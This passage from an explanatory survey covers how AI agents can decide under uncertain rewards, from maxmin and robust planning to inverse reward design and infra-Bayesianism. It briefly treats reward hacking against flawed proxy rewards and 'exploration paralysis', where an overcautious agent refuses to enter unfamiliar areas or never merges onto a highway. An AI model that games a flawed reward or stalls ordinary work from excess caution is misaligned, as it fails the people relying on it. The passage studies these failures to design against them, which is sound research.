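Neither rule settles whether the robot should take the short route or the long one when p ranges from 0.01 to 0.07. A person in this position can look for other reasons to choose. *Should you go with your best guess?* suggests appealing to moral considerations that don't depend on an action's total consequences, or thinking more about how to decide. A robot has only the reasons its builders gave it, so they have to add something to the theory that settles the choice.

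The builders could let the robot pick arbitrarily. This needs only a random number generator, but a robot that picks afresh each time may cross the terrain one day and avoid it the next, and in a sequence like Elga's two bets it may miss a sure gain. Picking once and remembering the choice is safer. For example, the builders could choose one distribution from the set and have the robot maximise expected reward under it whenever the set doesn't determine which action to take. This brings back the single prior, but every choice the robot makes will be best under a distribution the builders could defend.

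They could instead name a default action, which the robot abandons only for an option that is better under every distribution. The same credal set can then produce a cautious robot or a reckless one, depending on the default. If the default is the long route, the robot drives across only when the highest value of p is below 0.04, as a maxmin robot would. If it is the short route, the robot goes round only when the lowest value of p is above 0.04, as if the most optimistic prior were correct.

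Deferring to a person suits suspended judgement best, because the robot can distinguish choices its evidence leaves open from those that are evenly balanced. It might toss a coin over the balanced ones and ask only about the open ones. But the builders then have to supply someone who can answer, a penalty for asking, and, again, a default for the robot to follow while it waits.

### How much maximality permits

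If a set of priors is wide enough, maximality may forbid almost nothing. Mogensen compares two charities between which the choice looks easy for someone who wants to do the most good. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 per wish. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for bed nets at about $4.50 each, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the foundation saved the life of a child under five for roughly $4,500.

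The choice between the two charities looks harder once effects on the distant future count. Saving children might increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children. A larger population might damage the environment but also produce more inventions. Any of these effects could slightly change the risk of human extinction, and so much is at stake in the distant future that a change of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could outweigh the lives saved today. Mogensen thinks a reasonable credal set would contain at least one distribution that puts Make-A-Wish ahead. If so, maximality permits a donation to either charity, and he expects much the same result for GiveWell's other top charities.

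Mogensen admits that he can't prove the set is that wide. Joyce's coin is a counterexample to the rule that the set should include every chance the evidence leaves open, since the evidence about the coin leaves every bias open and still supports a probability of exactly one half. Without an accepted rule for what belongs in the set, Mogensen's argument rests largely on intuition.

*Should you go with your best guess?* attributes the problem to the goal rather than the decision rule. Maximality can rule out many actions when the goal is an ordinary one. Under any sensible distribution, for example, walking blindly into the road is a bad way to avoid injury. The problem arises when the goal covers all the consequences of an action, for everyone, for ever. On this view, maximality could guide a robot whose reward covers a single trip, but it might permit nearly everything for an agent that had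 to count every later effect of its actions.

Other critics do blame the rule. Suppose an option's advantage over doing nothing ranges from −0.001 to 1,000,000. Maximality permits doing nothing. If the lower end rises to 0.001, maximality forbids doing nothing, although hardly anything has changed. These critics want preference, or the justification for it, to come in degrees. When neither option is better under every distribution, one version divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If p runs from 0.01 to 0.05, the short route's value ranges from 5 to 9, with a midpoint of 7 and a half-width of 2. The long route is always worth 6, so its half-width is 0. The robot then prefers the short route to degree (7 − 6)/(2 + 0), or 0.5.

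This gives more guidance, but a prospect that the agent's choice doesn't affect can reverse that choice. The background in the next table is such a prospect. It is worth 0, 10 and −10 under the three distributions that are the extreme points of a credal set.

| | First distribution | Second distribution | Third distribution | Midpoint of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Option B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
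| A with background | 4 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| B with background | 1 | 11 | −9 | 1 |

The rule favours A without the background and B with it, although the difference between A and B under each distribution is the same in both cases. Its defenders can answer that an agent should care about total outcomes, including the background, and that maximality's sudden jumps are worse. But a robot using the rule would need to know which unrelated parts of the world to count before it could compare two routes. Using the midpoint also singles out the kind of favourite that the set was meant to avoid.

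### Martin's argument from reliability

Martin (2026) argues for imprecision on different grounds, based on error rates. *Statistics, imprecise probabilities, and possibilistic inferential models*, a set of lectures in Munich, concludes that "imprecision is imperative" for anyone who wants reliable, probability-like statements from data without prior information.

"Reliable" has a specific meaning here. A method takes in data and gives every hypothesis a lower probability, which measures how strongly the data support it, and an upper probability, which measures how plausible it remains. The method goes wrong when it gives a true hypothesis a very low upper probability. Martin calls a method strongly valid if, for every α between 0 and 1 and every possible true value θ of the unknown quantity,

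P_θ(some true hypothesis gets an upper probability of α or less) ≤ α

where P_θ is the probability over repeated data sets when θ is the true value. With α = 0.05, the method may treat a true hypothesis as no more than 5% plausible in at most 5% of data sets. A hypothesis's lower probability is one minus the upper probability of its negation, so the method also gives more than 95% support to a false hypothesis in at most 5% of data sets.

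Ordinary posterior probabilities can't meet this standard. In 2019 Michael Balch, Martin and Scott Ferson proved the false confidence theorem, which applies to any method that turns data into a continuous probability distribution over θ. For any level of confidence short of certainty, and any share of data sets short of all of them, some false hypothesis will get more than that much probability in at least that share of data sets. For example, the hypothesis that θ lies outside a tiny region around its true value is false, but a spread-out distribution gives it nearly all the probability.

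Martin also gives a more ordinary example. He simulated 1,000 data sets of 25 points scattered around a straight line with an intercept of 0.3 and a slope of 0.1, which crosses zero at −3. A standard Bayesian analysis tended to give high probability to the false hypothesis that the line crosses zero somewhere above −1. Martin attributes this to the way probabilities add up. A false hypothesis can cover many values that each fit the data slightly, and their small probabilities can make a large total. He also points out that someone who bets at such odds will accept some gambles whatever the data turn out to be, even though those gambles lose money on average for some value of θ.

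Martin's own method gives each value of θ a plausibility, which is the probability, if that value were true, of getting data that fit it no better than the actual data do. A hypothesis is as plausible as the most plausible value it contains, whereas probability theory would add up the probabilities of its values. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times in ten tosses. If the coin is fair, only ten heads or ten tails would fit this badly, so the plausibility that it is fair is the p-value, 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

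The argument doesn't support every use of a set of priors. A method that always answered "between 0 and 1" would be valid but useless, so Martin also requires efficiency: a method should learn as much from the data as validity allows. *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion* (2026) notes that imprecision alone doesn't guarantee reliability. Martin also doesn't update each member of a credal set by Bayes' rule, which would learn nothing if the set initially contained every possible prior.

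A defender of a single prior can also reject the standard of calibration for arbitrary assertions. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) makes explicit that the theorem forces imprecision on those who want such calibration. Builders who care only about whether the designers would forbid this terrain may not mind that their method would mislead them about other questions. That is a reasonable reply if they have a trustworthy prior for that one question, but the robot's builders don't.

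Martin's method gives a clear answer about what the robot has learned. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) adapts an example from the philosopher Karl Popper, in which one hypothesis is that all swans are white and the other is that all swans are black except in Raleigh, North Carolina, where they are all white. If researchers look for swans only in Raleigh, a Bayesian's odds between the two hypotheses never change, however many white swans turn up. Martin's method gives each hypothesis an upper probability of one and a lower probability of zero.

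Likewise, after training on grass and dirt, every value of the reward for lava remains fully plausible and none has any support. This describes the evidence accurately and requires no prior over rewards. Validity limits errors in what a method reports about the unknown reward, but the robot at the edge of the lava still needs a rule for turning that report into an action.

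## The case for planning against the worst plausible reward

Maxmin expected utility ranks every option by a single number, the option's lower expectation, so unlike maximality it gives the robot at the edge of the lava a definite answer. Economists have worked out which preferences lead to this rule, and AI researchers have found ways to apply it to problems with many steps.

### The axioms behind maxmin

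Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) set out the axioms in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which a journal published in 1989. Their agent chooses between acts. An act assigns a lottery to every possible state of the world, so a bet on red is an act that yields $100 if the ball is red and nothing if it is black. They assume the following:

- The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
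- If f is better than g and g is better than h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse (continuity).
- If f gives at least as good a lottery as g in every state, the agent likes f at least as much as g (monotonicity).
- Mixing f and g with the same constant act, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one the agent prefers (certainty-independence). A constant act gives the same lottery in every state.
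- If the agent is indifferent between two acts, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one (uncertainty aversion).
- The agent is not indifferent between all acts.

The theorem is that an agent satisfies the first five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probability distributions such that it ranks every act f by

min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

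The sixth axiom makes the set C unique. The utility function is unique apart from its zero and unit.

Certainty-independence replaces von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which applies to mixtures with any act, not only constant ones. The stronger axiom prevents an agent from valuing a hedge. If an agent is indifferent between a $100 bet on red and a $100 bet on black from Ellsberg's unknown urn, independence requires a coin toss between the two bets to be as good as either. But if q is the share of red balls, the coin toss wins with probability ½q + ½(1 − q), which is ½ for every q. When q can be anything from 0 to 1, the toss raises the lower expectation from $0 to $50. Uncertainty aversion lets the agent value this protection. Mixing with a constant act provides no such protection, because a constant act is worth the same in every state, so certainty-independence can still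 hold for an agent that values hedging.

Anyone who rejected completeness in the coherence arguments will reject the first axiom here for the same reason. Maxmin gives up independence and keeps completeness, while maximality does the opposite.

The theorem also leaves open which set of priors to use. Any closed, convex set is consistent with the axioms, from a single prior to the vacuous set, which contains every prior. An observer who knew all of an agent's preferences could work out its set, but a robot has no preferences until its builders program it. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that the set might represent a Bayesian's beliefs when there is too little information to form one prior, or that it might contain the distributions that are possible in a statistical problem. In the second case, the theorem supports a minimax rule that Abraham Wald proposed in 1950. In the first, two agents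 with the same evidence could have different sets because one is more cautious than the other.

### Planning over many steps

An agent that plans against the worst reward in a set R looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over r in R of E[total reward of π under r]

Planning against the worst reward function in R is the same as maxmin with the vacuous set of distributions over R, because an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. In the two-route example, the robot takes the route around the terrain whatever the value of p, as long as R includes the reward function that forbids the terrain. The builders no longer choose p, but they still choose which reward functions to include in R.

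In a long task there are far too many policies to compare one by one. Grand-Clément (2026) explains the standard solution in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes. Let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The visit frequency μ(s, a) adds up, over all steps t, γᵗ times the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. The expected return is then

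Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a)

much as a shopping bill is a sum of quantities times prices. The quantities have to be consistent with the way the world works. For every state s′,

Σ_a μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a)

where p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The left side counts visits to s′ and the right side counts starts and arrivals. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations come from some policy, namely the one that takes action a in state s with probability μ(s, a) / Σ_b μ(s, b). The planner can therefore choose the frequencies directly and read the policy off them afterwards.

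For a finite list of reward functions r₁ to r_K, the planner has to

maximise t, subject to t ≤ Σ μ(s, a) rᵢ(s, a) for every i

along with the equations above. Here t is the return that the policy guarantees. Everything is linear in t and μ, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently.

The same approach works when R is a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, as when each kind of terrain has a lowest and a highest possible reward. The worst reward is always at a corner. Thirty separate ranges already give about a billion corners, but the planner doesn't need to list them. If R contains the rewards that satisfy Ar ≥ b, then by linear programming duality

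min {μ · r : Ar ≥ b} = max {b · y : Aᵀy = μ, y ≥ 0}

and the planner can maximise b · y over y and μ together. All this depends on the return being linear in the reward. It isn't linear in the transition probabilities, which is why planning against the worst possible dynamics needs stronger assumptions.

The best policy may have to randomise. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, there is a single state with two actions. Under one reward function the first action pays 1 and the second pays 0, and under the other it is the reverse. An agent that takes the first action with probability x has a worst-case return of

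min{x, 1 − x} / (1 − γ)

which is highest at x = ½. With γ = 0.9, always taking the same action guarantees nothing, while tossing a coin at every step guarantees 5. This is the same hedge as the coin toss between red and black.

The example assumes that the agent never sees its rewards. If it did, it could pick an action at random on the first step, find out which reward function was true, and get a total reward of 9.5 on average. Suppose the builders then add every weighted average of the two reward functions to the set. One of these gives a reward of ½ for each action, so even an agent that sees its rewards can guarantee only 5 instead of 9.5.

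When R is closed, bounded and convex, it makes no difference whether the agent or an imagined adversary chooses first. R then contains a least favourable reward function, under which no policy does better than the worst-case policy. In the example, this function is the equal-weight average of the two original candidates and assigns ½ to each action. A Bayesian who gave those candidates equal probability could also toss a coin, but would have no reason to prefer this to always taking the first action. A worst-case planner therefore still acts on something like a prior, which is determined by the shape of the set.

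A hedge can also make the best policy depend on where the agent starts. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent acts once, in state A or state B, and the rewards depend on an unknown t between 0 and 1. In A, the best action gives a reward of 1 − t. In B, the agent can choose a reward of 0 or a gamble with a reward of 2t − 1. If it knows it will start in B, it declines the gamble, because the reward could be as low as −1. If it is equally likely to start in either state, it should plan to take the gamble in B with probability ½, because the gamble's reward is highest when the reward in A is lowest. This raises its guaranteed expected reward from 0 to ¼. But if it plans again after finding itself in B, it will decline the gamble, so its builders have to make it keep to the original plan.

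### The apprentice and the adversary

In apprenticeship learning, a program watches an expert and tries to do at least as well without knowing the reward. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed in 2004 that the program match the expert on features such as speed and number of collisions. If the reward is a weighted sum of these features, matching every feature earns the same reward as the expert whatever the weights are, but it also means that a program learning from a bad driver will drive badly.

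Syed and Schapire (2007) turned the problem into a game in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. The apprentice chooses a policy π and an adversary chooses the weights w, which can't be negative and must add up to one. If F(π) lists the discounted feature totals of the policy, the apprentice maximises

min over w of [w · F(π) − w · F(expert)]

The optimal policy's worst-case advantage over the expert is never negative. The order of play makes no difference, so we can suppose the adversary chooses first. For any fixed weights, some policy is at least as good as the expert's.

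Their algorithm starts with equal weights on all the features. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, then moves weight towards the features on which that policy did worst compared with the expert. After the last round, the apprentice picks one of these policies at random and keeps to it. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

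Syed and Schapire tested the game-playing apprentice in a simple driving simulator. One expert drove fast and had 1.1 collisions a second. The feature-matching apprentice did the same, while the game-playing apprentice drove equally fast with 0.5 collisions a second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions a second. After watching this expert, the game-playing apprentice drove at medium speed and had no collisions. It did just as well with no expert to watch.

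The apprentice could outperform the expert because the designers ruled out negative weights, so speed, clear space and staying on the road could never lower the reward. Designers who aren't sure whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative. If they do this for every feature, the guaranteed advantage over the expert falls to zero and the apprentice copies the expert, including the collisions. The improvement therefore depended on the designers ruling out some reward functions. They could reasonably rule out rewards that favor car crashes, but the designer who never thought of lava could not have known to rule out rewards that favor it.

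### The planner in inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the robot build its own set of reward functions by sampling from the reward posterior. This requires the probability that Alice would write a given reward function, but exp(βV) is only proportional to that probability, so the robot has to divide by a total over all the functions she might have written. The total is different for each candidate true reward, and every term in it requires solving a planning problem. The researchers tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of the functions Alice might have written. The other treats her function as β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in training and applies the usual methods for learning from demonstrations.

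Given a sample of reward functions, the robot can look for the worst one over a whole route or at each step separately. Suppose one sampled function gives −10 for lava and 0 for mud, and another gives the reverse. A route that crosses one square of each scores −10 under either function, but taking the worst at each step gives −20. The step-by-step version is more cautious, and it was much more reliable in preliminary tests. The researchers suspect that the whole-route version does worse because it depends on the sample including a single function that gives low reward to every dangerous terrain.

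Apart from the lava, the test maps had the same mix of terrain as the training maps, 70% dirt and 30% grass. In the easier tests, the robot had an indicator for lava. In the harder ones, it saw only 50 numbers for each square, and Alice's function was built from examples of the terrain she knew about, with values of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot still tended to avoid lava when her function used the 50 numbers directly. It did worse when her function relied on a classifier that sorted every square into one of the familiar kinds. In another test, the robot had two sensors whose readings had always matched in training, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The robot went to the target that both sensors identified correctly.

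The planner also needs a baseline to compare routes with, because adding a constant to the features can change a worst-case choice, though it doesn't affect an agent that maximises expected reward. If every sampled reward function gives the starting state zero reward, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If they all give zero reward to the average features from training, it tends to repeat what it did in training. The robot can also compare each route with all the others under the same reward function. The training average worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps, and the researchers expect the best baseline to vary from case to case.

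The number of samples can look like a computational detail, but it also affects how cautious the robot is. Suppose the robot from the two-route example takes the long route whenever at least one of its N sampled reward functions forbids the terrain. If each sample has a 0.01 probability of forbidding it, the robot takes the long route with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is about 10% for 10 samples, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. If the probability per sample is 0.10, the robot takes the long route about 65% of the time with only 10 samples.

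### Why assume the worst?

The main reason for worst-case planning is that an optimiser tends to choose options whose reward it has overestimated. Suppose 100 routes are equally good, and the robot's estimate of each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the route with the highest estimate will look about 2.5 units better than it is. With 1,000 routes, the figure rises to about 3.2, because more options mean more chances for a large error. The same thing happened in the lava tests. If the classifier mistook even one square of lava for the target, a robot that trusted the classifier had a reason to go there.

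An error in one reward function is less likely to mislead a worst-case planner, because a route scores well only if it scores well under every reward function in the set. An error that inflates a route's score under one of them does no harm if the route scores low under another. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same idea to train policies against flawed reward functions.

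Defenders of a single prior can rightly reply that the optimiser's errors are a problem for agents that take estimates at face value, and that averaging over a correct posterior removes them without any pessimism. For example, if the true values of the routes also vary with a standard deviation of 1 around zero, a Bayesian halves every estimate, and the route it picks is then on average exactly as good as it expects. But this works only if the prior is right, so the case for planning against the worst is strongest where there is no evidence to check the prior against.

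### Paralysis and the replies to it

The standard objection to planning against the worst plausible reward is that the agent will do very little. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) raise it in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, describing a robot that avoids a patch of red flooring because it might be lava, and a car that never merges onto a busy highway. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) uses the term "exploration paralysis" for robots that wander around familiar areas and do not enter unmapped ones, often because the designers set the penalty for uncertainty too high.

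An agent following the maxmin rule freezes only when the set of reward functions makes some form of inaction look safe. If the set contains every reward function with values between −1 and 1, every policy has the same worst case, −1 at every step, so the rule doesn't favour standing still over any other policy. If the robot is carrying medicine and some reward functions in the set penalise delay heavily, waiting has a bad worst case too.

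A set can also let the agent work normally most of the time. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary safety limit is a form of worst-case planning. Suppose the agent's total harm must stay below a limit, and an adversary chooses how heavily to penalise each unit above it. While the agent stays within the limit, the adversary can do no better than a penalty of zero. If the agent exceeds it, the adversary picks the largest penalty in the set. As long as the set includes large enough penalties, the agent will pursue its task and respect the limit.

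Brown and colleagues' own remedy is to trade the worst cases off against the average. They maximise

λ E[ψ] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[ψ]

where ψ is the policy's return under a reward function drawn from the posterior. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average over the worst 1 − α share of the posterior, so with α = 0.95 it is the average of the worst 5%. The setting λ runs from 0, for an agent that cares only about the tail, to 1, for one that cares only about the average. A car should have a low λ, while a vacuum cleaner can afford a high one. With a finite sample of reward functions, this is again a linear programme. A later version, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), handles continuous states and unknown dynamics.

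For the robot that thinks the terrain is forbidden with probability 0.01, the short route has an expected reward of 9. Its choice depends on both settings:

| α | Tail average of the short route | The robot takes the short route if |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | λ is above 0.25 |
| 0.95 | −10 | λ is above 0.84 |
| 0.99 | −90 | λ is above 0.97 |

This compromise is maxmin with a particular credal set. Taking the worst 5% is the same as letting an adversary multiply the probability of any reward function by up to 20, which raises p from 0.01 to 0.20 and makes the short route worth −10. Averaging with λ moves the adversary's p back towards 0.01, and the robot switches routes when p crosses the old threshold of 0.04. The prior still matters because the posterior is still at the centre of the set. For example, a robot that started with p = 0.10 takes the long route at every setting.

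Brown and colleagues tested the method on a factory machine with four stages of wear. Replacing parts has a fairly predictable cost, while doing nothing is cheap on average but increasingly risks a very expensive failure. They sampled 2,000 reward functions and set α to 0.99. With λ = 1, the agent never replaced anything. With λ = 0, it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages and always did in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ slightly reduced expected return but greatly improved returns in the tail.

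In a second test, the agent saw one demonstration that kept to white squares and had to decide whether to cut across red ones. At the most cautious setting, it took a shortcut through a red square, because some of the sampled reward functions gave white squares nearly as low a reward. When the researchers measured returns relative to the demonstrator's, the agent at the same setting avoided red completely, because the demonstrator had never been there. Both versions of the method did better, on average and in the tail, than a pure worst-case method and a method that ignored risk. This is expected, because the linear programme maximises a mixture of those two measures under the same posterior that the researchers used to score the results. The test doesn't show how the policies would do if the posterior were wrong.

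*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst of its most probable world models. It adds models in order of posterior probability until their total exceeds a threshold β. The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, and does so more often when the mentor seems likely to earn much more than its own pessimistic plan would. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. If β is high enough, then with high probability the agent will also never be the first to cause a given kind of event. These results require the true world to be among the agent's models. They also require the agent to observe its rewards, and the robot at the edge of the lava doesn't observe its rewards.

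Using β to choose which reward functions to consider makes the decision depend on the prior again. Suppose the two teams' robots apply the same rule to their candidate reward functions with β = 0.95. The first gives "harmless" a probability of 0.99, which exceeds β by itself, so the robot ignores the other possibility and drives across. The second gives "harmless" only 0.90, so it has to keep "forbidden" as well, and goes round. Raising β to 0.995 would make both robots go round, but a third team's robot that gave "forbidden" a probability of p = 0.001 would still drive across.

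## The case for infra-Bayesianism

Cohen and Hutter's results hold only if the true world is among the agent's models, an assumption called realizability. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel think that no agent in the real world can rely on this assumption. They developed infra-Bayesianism to avoid it, and presented their theory in 2020 in a series of online posts that begins with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

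### Worlds that no hypothesis describes

Their argument starts from the fact that the world contains the agent. An agent that learns by comparing many hypotheses has to work out what each one predicts, so each must be simpler than the agent. A complete description of the world would include the agent, so it can't be simpler than the agent. Kosoy gave a second version of the argument on the podcast AXRP, saying that nobody can give you a reliable prediction of what you will do, because you might listen to it and do the opposite. The same problem comes up between agents. A powerful agent may be able to model a weaker one exactly, but two agents can't both model each other exactly, since each model would have to contain a model of its owner.

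A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all false may still do reasonably well, but there is no guarantee. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes an agent that watches a series of coin tosses and assumes that they are independent, with an unknown bias. If it starts out thinking all biases equally likely, its probability of heads on the next toss is

(heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2)

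If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the agent's probability of heads settles at one half, which is the best an agent with these hypotheses can do. But suppose the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the run of 16 heads, the agent has seen 21 heads in 31 tosses and gives heads a probability of 22/33, or two thirds. The next 32 tosses are tails. The first 11 bring the probability down to one half, and by the end of the run the agent gives tails a probability of about two thirds, just before 64 heads. More data doesn't help, because every run is twice as long as the one before.

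An agent can sometimes learn about things it can't simulate. One reader of Gelb's post described a learner that has to identify a function on networks. The function gives either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks, but the learner can tell which one it has by asking about a network in which every point is connected to every other. The answer is the number of points in the first case and 1 in the second. Another reader replied, convincingly though without proof, that such examples are rare and that nobody is likely to find a class of hypotheses that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

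Gelb's main example is a betting game against Omega, an agent that predicts its opponents very well. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each combination of answers has a probability of 1/4. Omega chooses which question to ask. The opponent can refuse to bet, or can answer and win $1.10 if right and lose $1 if wrong. Bob, a Bayesian, has a single joint distribution over the right answers and Omega's choice. Whichever question he hears, one of the two answers has a probability of at least one half under that distribution, so betting on it looks worth at least 5 cents. But Omega knows what he would answer to each question and asks one that he will get wrong if there is one. Bob would get both right only a quarter of the time, so his real average is

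1/4 × $1.10 − 3/4 × $1 = −$0.475

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, keeps every distribution that gives each combination of answers a probability of 1/4, without restricting Omega's choice. Whatever answers she plans to give, the lower expectation of betting is −$0.475 or less, while refusing is worth zero, so she refuses.

Gelb calls this a Dutch book, although Bob loses on average and not in every round. Bob could avoid these losses by adopting the hypothesis that Omega's choice of question depends on how he will answer. But somebody would have to think of that hypothesis and add it to his prior, just as somebody would have had to think of lava. Ingrid refuses without any theory of how Omega chooses.

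### Laws

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be true without describing the whole world. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits, and an agent suspects that every second bit is 0 but has no idea about the others, which may follow a rule too complicated for it to compute. Kosoy represents this hypothesis by the set of all probability distributions that make every second bit 0 with certainty. An average of these distributions could not replace the set, because it would also assign definite probabilities to the other bits.

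When the agent can act, what happens also depends on its policy. A law Λ therefore gives, for each policy π, a credal set Λ(π) of probability distributions over histories, where a history is a full sequence of actions and observations. If U is the total reward of a history, the value of a policy under the law is

V(π, Λ) = min over P in Λ(π) of E_P[U]

This is the policy's lower expectation, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest one. Kosoy and Appel use the name "Murphy" for whatever picks the worst distribution in the set. If the law is true, the agent gets at least V on average, whatever happens in the parts of the world that the law leaves open. It will usually get more if nothing is working against it. A law that allows just one distribution for each policy is an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis.

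The agent doesn't have to know which law is true. It normally has a prior over many laws, just as a Bayesian has a prior over many models. If law Λᵢ has weight wᵢ, the value of a policy is

Σ wᵢ V(π, Λᵢ)

The agent averages across laws and assumes the worst only within each one. It could instead pool the laws without weights and value a policy π at the lowest V(π, Λᵢ) across them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls the first combination a classical mixture and the second a Knightian one.

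The choice between them can change what the agent does. One reader of the introduction by Kosoy and Appel asked about an agent playing slot machines when a meteor might come through the ceiling. Suppose one law describes the machines, while another allows anything to happen, including the meteor. The agent can keep playing or call its family to say goodbye.

| | Slot-machine law | Meteor law | Classical mixture (0.95 and 0.05) | Knightian mixture |
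|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Say goodbye | 1 | 0.5 | 0.975 | 0.5 |

The agent spends its life saying goodbye under the Knightian mixture, but plays the machines under the classical mixture, because there the meteor law makes so little difference to the comparison between actions. A law under which all actions are equally good would have no effect on that choice. This is the infra-Bayesian answer to the worry that an agent prepared for every possibility will do nothing, though whether it works depends on the weights.

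### An update that keeps to the plan

An agent needs only sets of distributions if it chooses a whole policy in advance and follows it. If it reconsiders the policy as it learns, it also needs an update rule, and the obvious one causes problems.

Ellsberg's 1961 paper has a second problem, with a single urn, that brings this out. The urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. The probability q of drawing a black ball can therefore be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of yellow is 2/3 − q. A bet on "black or yellow" that pays 1 is worth 2/3 for every q. A bet on "red or yellow" is worth

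1/3 + (2/3 − q) = 1 − q

which can be as low as 1/3. An agent that compares lower expectations prefers "black or yellow", as people very often do.

The bet can also be split into two steps. Someone draws a ball and looks at it. If it is yellow, the agent gets 1. If not, the agent hears "not yellow" and has to choose red or black, and gets 1 if it chooses correctly. Planning to choose black is the same as betting on "black or yellow", so the agent plans to choose black.

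Suppose the agent hears "not yellow" and updates each distribution in its set by Bayes' rule. If there are no black balls, the ball is certainly red. If there are no yellow balls, red has a probability of 1/3 and black 2/3. The lower expectation is now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent chooses red. This leaves it with the "red or yellow" bet, which it had valued at half as much as the other bet, even though it knew from the start that it might hear "not yellow". Decision theorists call such an agent dynamically inconsistent. Grand-Clément's agent had the same problem when it planned to gamble in state B and then decided not to once it got there.

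Kosoy and Appel's solution is to keep a record of what was at stake in the possibilities that the agent has ruled out. Their agent's beliefs are sets of a-measures. In the simple form that Aryal and colleagues use, an a-measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor, and b is a constant. Neither λ nor b can be negative. The a-measure values a payoff function f at

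λ E_μ[f] + b

and the lower expectation of f is the lowest such value in the set. An ordinary probability distribution is an a-measure with λ = 1 and b = 0.

On making an observation, the agent changes each a-measure in two ways. It removes the weight on histories that the observation rules out, without scaling up the rest. It then adds to b the expected payoff it would have received in those histories. In symbols,

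(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

where L is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others, g is the payoff function, and μ(·) stands for an expected value under μ.

In the urn problem, the observation rules out yellow. A yellow ball would have paid 1, so the constant becomes the probability of yellow.

| | Weight on red | Weight on black | Constant | Value of choosing red | Value of choosing black |
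|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No black balls (q = 0) | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| No yellow balls (q = 2/3) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Lower expectation | | | | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The agent still prefers black by the same margin as before the draw. Only the two extreme values of q need checking, because the update is linear and so doesn't create new corners in the set.

The last step shifts and rescales all the values so that a constant payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a constant payoff of 1 is worth 1. The values in this example already meet that condition, so they stay at 2/3 and 1/3. This step can't change the agent's preferences, because it adjusts every option in the same way. If the set contains only one a-measure, the whole procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, notes that the procedure is equivalent to a rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already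 described in different mathematical language.

### Branches that did not happen

The drawback of this consistency is that the agent's choice depends on events that it knows did not occur. Suppose a yellow ball would have paid nothing. The constants are then zero, and the lower expectation is 1/3 for choosing red and 0 for choosing black. So after hearing "not yellow", the agent picks black if yellow would have paid and red if it would not, although the ball is the same either way.

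More strangely, in the version where yellow pays nothing, an agent that has heard "not yellow" has no reason to exchange its bet on red for a sure payoff of 1. Before rescaling, the sure payoff is worth 1/3 + q, which is 1/3 in the worst case, the same as the bet. The agent is still guarding against an urn with no black balls, in which red would be certain anyway. Builders could add a rule for breaking such ties, but an agent that updated each distribution separately would not need one here, because it would value the sure payoff at 1 and the bet at 1/3.

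The agent's plans for the other branches matter too. In an example from the 2020 introduction, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments, COPY and REVERSE HEADS. COPY pays 1 if the agent names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. REVERSE HEADS pays 0.5 after tails whatever the agent says, but after heads it pays 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for "heads". Suppose the coin has landed heads.

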